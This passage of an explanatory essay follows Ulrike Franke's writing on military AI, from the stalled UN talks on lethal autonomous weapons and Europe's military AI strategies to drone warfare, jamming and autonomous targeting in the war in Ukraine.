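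Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept any negotiations. Løvold blames the United States as well. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a news agency report published by Geo News, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules but attributes the weakened outcome to Russia. The two accounts are compatible, since the United States opposed binding rules and Russia refused the last compromises.

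Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others would view it less favorably. A diplomat who attended told the agency that a protocol was at least still possible, with a short deadline.

### Her forecast after eight years

Franke has made no known comment on the September text or the November conference, so any comparison of them with her 2018 judgement is someone else's.

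Franke was right about the outcome. Eight years later, states had no binding rules because some of them would not limit their own options, which was the reason she gave. Her ranking of the causes also holds up fairly well. In 2026 the UN secretary-general, the Pope and the Red Cross all called for binding rules, and the states that opposed such rules did not give way.

Her judgement applies less well to states in general. Reaching Critical Will counted a joint statement by 42 states among the highlights of the September 2025 session. Shortly before the review conference, more than 70 states supported negotiating a legal instrument, according to a Red Cross figure that Bot Mutiny cites. Geo News reports that around 100 favour binding rules. These figures are for different things, so they do not show exactly how much support has grown, but most states now say they would accept legal limits.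 In November, the consensus rule allowed a small minority to overrule them.

A state with no prospect of building autonomous weapons gives up almost nothing by supporting a treaty. Germany supports one too, but defines LAWS so narrowly that the treaty would not affect its own plans. Franke's phrase about limited willingness may therefore apply to some of the treaty's supporters too. Accepting rules that restrict weapons they intend to buy would be better evidence of their willingness.

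The European split that Franke described has narrowed. France and Germany, which in 2018 held a position between Austria and the opponents of a ban, appear to have joined the call for a negotiating mandate, and Ireland led the coalition supporting that call. Individual governments did much of what she had asked of Europe, though without the common EU position she had found missing. Writing during the conference, Marxsen still thought Germany needed to be urged to work hard for international rules.

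The questions Franke raised in March 2019 also remain open. The draft from 2:00 on Saturday would have answered at least part of them by committing states to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words as well, and they were no longer in the text by 3:30.

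## Military AI in Europe and the lessons of the war in Ukraine

In *Not smart enough*, an ECFR paper published in December 2019, Franke argued that Europeans talked a great deal about banning killer robots and very little about other military uses of AI. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, she turned to how both sides were using new technology.

### France, Germany and Britain in 2019

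For the 2019 paper, Franke drew on official documents, interviews, private conversations, reports on industry projects and an off-the-record workshop in September 2019. These sources are good for finding out what governments say about military AI. They are less reliable on what armed forces do, since much of that is secret and readers cannot check the private conversations. Franke called her account of national positions a snapshot.

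France had gone furthest. Its national AI strategy of March 2018, which an engineer from the defence procurement agency helped write, named defence as one of four priority sectors. The Ministry of Defence planned to put €100 million a year into AI research. In September 2019 France became the first European state to publish a military AI strategy. The ministry's team described the United States and China as AI "superpowers", placed France in a second circle with countries such as Germany, Israel and Japan, and worried repeatedly about dependence on foreign companies.

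By Franke's count, one sentence of Germany's 47-page national AI strategy dealt with security and defence, and it left the subject to the Defence Ministry. The ministries for research, the economy and labour had led the drafting, and they mostly wanted to keep German manufacturers competitive. In October 2019, to general surprise, the army's concept office published a position paper that covered image recognition, maintenance and training as well as weapons. A co-author told Franke privately that the Defence Ministry was not particularly pleased.

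Britain was in between. Its armed forces had many AI projects and concept papers but no overall strategy, so Franke found it hard to tell what the government wanted. Britain's national documents discussed no military use of AI except LAWS.

Franke partly blamed the argument over killer robots for this neglect. She called the campaigners' engagement laudable, but thought it had narrowed public debate to one of the most extreme uses of military AI. Armies could also use AI to search sensor data, predict when an aircraft part will fail, route supplies or find weaknesses in software. Her main example was Germany, whose government seemed comfortable speaking publicly only about the control of autonomous weapons. The German think tank Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik ran an international panel on regulating them, but Franke found no study of what new capabilities AI might give the Bundeswehr,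 the German armed forces.

Her evidence shows that the narrow debate and the neglect occurred together, but not that one caused the other. France took part in the same UN talks, faced the same campaigners and still wrote a military AI strategy. Germany's older unease about military power probably explains more of the neglect. Franke allowed for this, writing that some national differences seemed to have deep philosophical or cultural roots. A weaker version of her complaint is more convincing: in a country already reluctant to discuss military technology, arms control gave politicians a respectable way to talk about AI without deciding what the army should do with it.

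Some peace researchers now make a similar complaint. PRIF Blog's *Emerging Technologies* (2026), which grew out of a workshop at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, describes public debate as "fixated on the dangers" of military technology. The researchers there want to use such technology to verify arms control agreements, whereas Franke wanted European governments to think about military capability as well.

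### Coordination with red lines

Franke recommended above all that the European Commission draft a coordinating strategy for military AI. The Commission would identify areas for joint work, such as shared systems for training algorithms, and set red lines on matters such as developing and using LAWS. Member states would then respond with their own plans. The Commission already coordinated civilian AI strategies in this way.

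The red lines are compatible with Franke's doubts about a general ban, because a limit that only EU governments adopt does not require Russia or the United States to sign. She did not say what the limit should be, though, so the Commission would have faced the same drafting problem as the diplomats in Geneva.

The EU did set one such limit in 2021, in the regulation establishing the European Defence Fund. The fund cannot finance lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control. This restriction is much narrower than a ban, because member states can still develop such weapons at their own expense.

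Franke also warned about the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a French, German and Spanish project for a crewed fighter that would fly with swarms of autonomous drones. She expected the project to run into problems if France pushed for more AI, potentially as far as LAWS, and Germany did not. By 2025 FCAS was in serious trouble, but mainly because Dassault and Airbus were fighting over who would lead work on the fighter. The disagreement Franke feared has also become less likely now that Germany accepts some uses of weapons without human interaction.

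### What AI did in the first two years of the war

Franke and Jenny Söderström published *Star Tech Enterprise* with ECFR in September 2023. They found that AI was used throughout the war but was hard to identify, because it mostly improved equipment that armies already had. The American firm Primer used AI to transcribe and translate Russian communications. Helsing, a European developer of military AI, worked with Ukrainian forces on satellite images. Ukraine's defence ministry used Clearview's facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers and notify their relatives.

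Most of these are the unglamorous uses that Franke had, in 2019, accused Europeans of overlooking, so the early part of the war supported her on that point. It gave less support to the experts she had cited on cyberspace, many of whom expected some of the most important AI-enabled changes there. Russian cyberattacks were frequent but seemed to have only limited effect on the battlefield.

AI also helped to find targets. Software alerted a person to a possible target, and once the person confirmed it, the details went automatically to Ukraine's battle management system. Franke and Söderström wrote that this had cut the time from detecting a target to destroying it to just over 30 seconds. They did not say which weapon was used or how often this speed was achieved. An artillery shell takes roughly half a minute to fly ten kilometres, so the figure is probably a best case.

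Even in the best case, the person has only a few seconds to decide, which is too little time to follow Franke's earlier advice to question the software. The 2023 paper presents the shorter time as a military achievement and does not discuss how it affects human judgement.

Franke and Söderström were more sceptical about Russian AI. In June 2023, Russian-language Telegram channels reported that the Lancet-3, a drone that circles before diving into its target, was using AI to analyse images. Franke and Söderström called such claims difficult to verify and cited the analyst Sam Bendett, who saw a gap between what Russia's military leaders said about AI and what their forces achieved with it.

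A few months later, Franke gave these reports more weight. In *Transformation technologique et stratégique de la guerre*, an article based on a lecture that February, Franke (2024) noted a growing number of claims that newer Lancets could find and engage targets autonomously. She wrote that the world was getting closer to LAWS. She still described the effects of AI on the battlefield as gradual, and thought AI had not, or perhaps not yet, fundamentally changed war.

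### From buying more drones to adapting faster

One lesson of the 2023 paper was that quantity still matters. By one estimate, Ukraine was losing up to 10,000 drones a month, while the Bundeswehr had six types of drone and fewer than 100 of each. Europeans were meanwhile developing a large drone that could cost €200 million per aircraft. Franke and Söderström advised them to buy more systems they could afford to lose, and to plan for a rapid increase in production.

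*Drones in Ukraine*, an undated ECFR article that probably appeared in 2025, reports that Ukraine began 2024 with a target of one million drones for the year and raised it to two million in March. In October, President Zelensky announced that the country could make up to four million a year. Russia was reportedly keeping pace.

Franke had earlier advised buying in larger numbers, but she became more doubtful about stockpiles. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 was so useful against the first Russian assault that it inspired a popular song, but by 2024 air defences had made it unimportant. She wrote that if European countries had bought 100,000 quadcopters in 2023, which seemed sensible at the time, the drones would very likely have since become largely useless. She now put more weight on an industry that could expand production and change its designs quickly, with modular drones and interchangeable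 parts.

Such an industry is harder to acquire than a stockpile of drones. Companies will keep spare capacity only if somebody pays for it, and an army that comes under attack has to fight the first weeks with what it already owns. Franke's argument is about drones, not shells or missiles, since she called refilling Europe's depleted arsenals urgent. She also pointed out that most drone components come from China, which was restricting exports. A European factory that can redesign a drone in a week is not much use if it cannot get motors, and she wanted Europe to make more of these components itself.

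She also warned that Ukraine could be "a peak moment for drone warfare". Small civilian drones suit a land war fought over short distances. They would be less useful at sea or in bad weather, and might be hard to obtain in a war involving China. Ukraine also used them in place of artillery shells and anti-tank weapons it lacked. An army with enough of both might need fewer drones. For these reasons, Franke thought it could be a dangerous miscalculation to conclude that small, cheap drones had beaten large, sophisticated ones.

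### How jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

Defences against drones improved almost as fast as the drones. In her 2024 article, Franke described electronic warfare so intense that at times no drone could take off. Most small attack drones use radio to send video to a pilot and receive steering commands. A jammer transmits noise on those frequencies, so the pilot loses the picture, the controls or both. This often happens in the last seconds of an attack, when the drone is low and close to a jammer that protects the target.

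Engineers have found several ways around this, which leave the pilot with different amounts of control.

| Drone | Effect of jamming the radio link | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled | The pilot loses control and the attack usually fails | The pilot |
| Connected by fibre-optic cable | None, because commands travel through the cable | The pilot |
| Equipped with machine-vision lock-on | The drone flies the last stretch by itself | The pilot, before the link breaks |
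| Fully autonomous | None, because the drone needs no link | Software, within limits that people set before launch |

Jamming therefore does not make full autonomy unavoidable. A cable keeps the pilot in control to the end, but it limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Lock-on avoids those problems as long as the pilot can see the target before the link fails. The military case for letting software choose the target is strongest where jamming covers a wide area, because the pilot may never see the target. In *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an article on AI-guided drones for the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, Maksym Savanevskyi explains why jamming may be losing its effect on them and discusses dummy targets as another defence.

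The best-documented case of full autonomy is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, one of a group of about six drones exploded at a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. None of the drones was transmitting radio signals. In the wreckage, Ukrainian investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers loaded with images of the terrain, but no antennas. They said they could tell from the code what kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise. They believe that an operator sent it towards the petrol station and that the software then picked a final target, such as a propane tank.

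Ukraine is a party to the war and has an interest in how people see this attack. The New York Times reporters examined two similar wrecks, but their article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three civilians. Still, a drone without an antenna cannot receive commands from a pilot, and if the investigators have read the code correctly, it was doing more than flying to fixed coordinates.

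*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a drone that failed to clear a building and went off near people who were sheltering. Its operators had "selected a target category, not a victim", Castellanos-Jankiewicz wrote. He argues that once a drone is out of contact, people can be held legally responsible only for what they did before the launch. International criminal law generally requires intent, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if the drone causes an unforeseeable death. Franke did not make this argument for a treaty in 2018, when she was more concerned that investigators might not know which country had attacked.

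The evidence is thinner for the Ukrainian test of 2024, in which drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) attributes the story to a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry, which has a commercial interest in showing that such drones work. Small Wars Journal reports that the test happened only once, involved ten quadcopters and killed two soldiers. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, but the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy wants them changed.

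Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and the former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine was testing systems in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. But Meduza reported that, as of August, the two armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets that an operator had already chosen. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will end human targeting completely. Jamming does create an incentive to remove the operator, but the risks of hitting one's own troops or wasting drones on dummies are reasons to keep one, and nobody yet knows how well the new systems avoid these mistakes.

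The hardware is no longer much of an obstacle. The Nvidia computers cost a few hundred dollars. The model in question is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets (Ruberry 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). In 2018 Franke thought militias and terrorists were unlikely to acquire military-grade autonomous weapons, which now looks too optimistic, at least for simple attack drones. The availability of the hardware also suggests that containment, one of the options she listed in 2019, would be very difficult.

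### A change of emphasis

Franke neither repeats nor withdraws her doubts about a general ban in her texts on the war from 2023, 2024 and about 2025. The 2024 article mentions LAWS in one sentence. The later ECFR article mentions autonomy once, in a list of innovations ranging from cardboard drones to AI, and does not mention regulation. She may have said more on the two podcasts she works on, *Sicherheitshalber* and the French *Collimateur*, which are listed on her RUSI profile.

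In these texts, Franke's emphasis changes, but she does not declare a change of position. In 2018 she wrote about autonomous weapons mostly as a danger that states should try to limit. After the invasion she wrote mostly about what European armed forces should learn, buy and build. She described the fast pace of innovation in Ukraine, including greater autonomy, as "an imperative to avoid defeat". This was an observation about two armies at war, not a recommendation to take people out of targeting. It fits her earlier view that military pressure would make limits hard to agree on.

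The shift leaves a gap in her advice. A European defence minister could learn from *Drones in Ukraine* how to organise production, but not whether a drone that loses contact with its operator should abort the attack or continue. Any army preparing to fight under Russian jamming will have to decide this, starting with the designers of its drones.

### What she shares with the modernisers

Giles Merritt, the founder of the think tank Friends of Europe, wants Europe to adopt military AI much faster. In *Without an AI boost, Europe's defences face obsolescence*, an undated article from the Biden years, he argues that European arms companies are preoccupied with skills shortages and outdated procurement while the United States and China move ahead. He saw only two significant specialist firms in Europe, Helsing and France's Preligens, and wrote that both were struggling to win contracts. He compares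 the neglect of AI with Europe's earlier failure to invest in drones, which some people had dismissed as "model aircraft".

Franke agrees with much of this and has made similar complaints about Germany since her doctoral thesis. Like Merritt, she wants faster procurement and more European suppliers.

Franke is more cautious about how much the technology can do. Merritt reports military warnings that AI will make conventional weapons obsolete, but Franke and Söderström pointed out that Ukraine's most urgent requests included tanks, artillery ammunition and fighter jets, and that Soviet-era air defences were playing a crucial role. They also thought that a new system matters less than how well an army integrates it. A country that follows this advice will spend some of its AI budget on training, communications and command staff.

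Franke also worries more than Merritt about who owns the technology. In 2023, Ukrainian forces sometimes had to change their operations because of Elon Musk's decisions about where his Starlink satellites would provide internet access. Franke and Söderström wanted closer partnerships with private companies, but on terms that would not expose governments to "the whims of CEOs or boards". Merritt's main concern was that the companies had too little money, but that has since changed. *AI*, a critical report on the autonomous weapons industry by Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026), describes private capital and NATO funds pouring into European defence technology, with Helsing among the beneficiaries. More European suppliers would reduce dependence on Musk, but a government can also become dependent on a European company.

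Merritt feared that the EU's laudable concern with the dangers of AI could hold back a well-funded defence project. The AI Act, which came out of that concern, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it is a much smaller obstacle than he suggested. Because of the exemption, it also sets none of the red lines on autonomous weapons that Franke had asked for in 2019.
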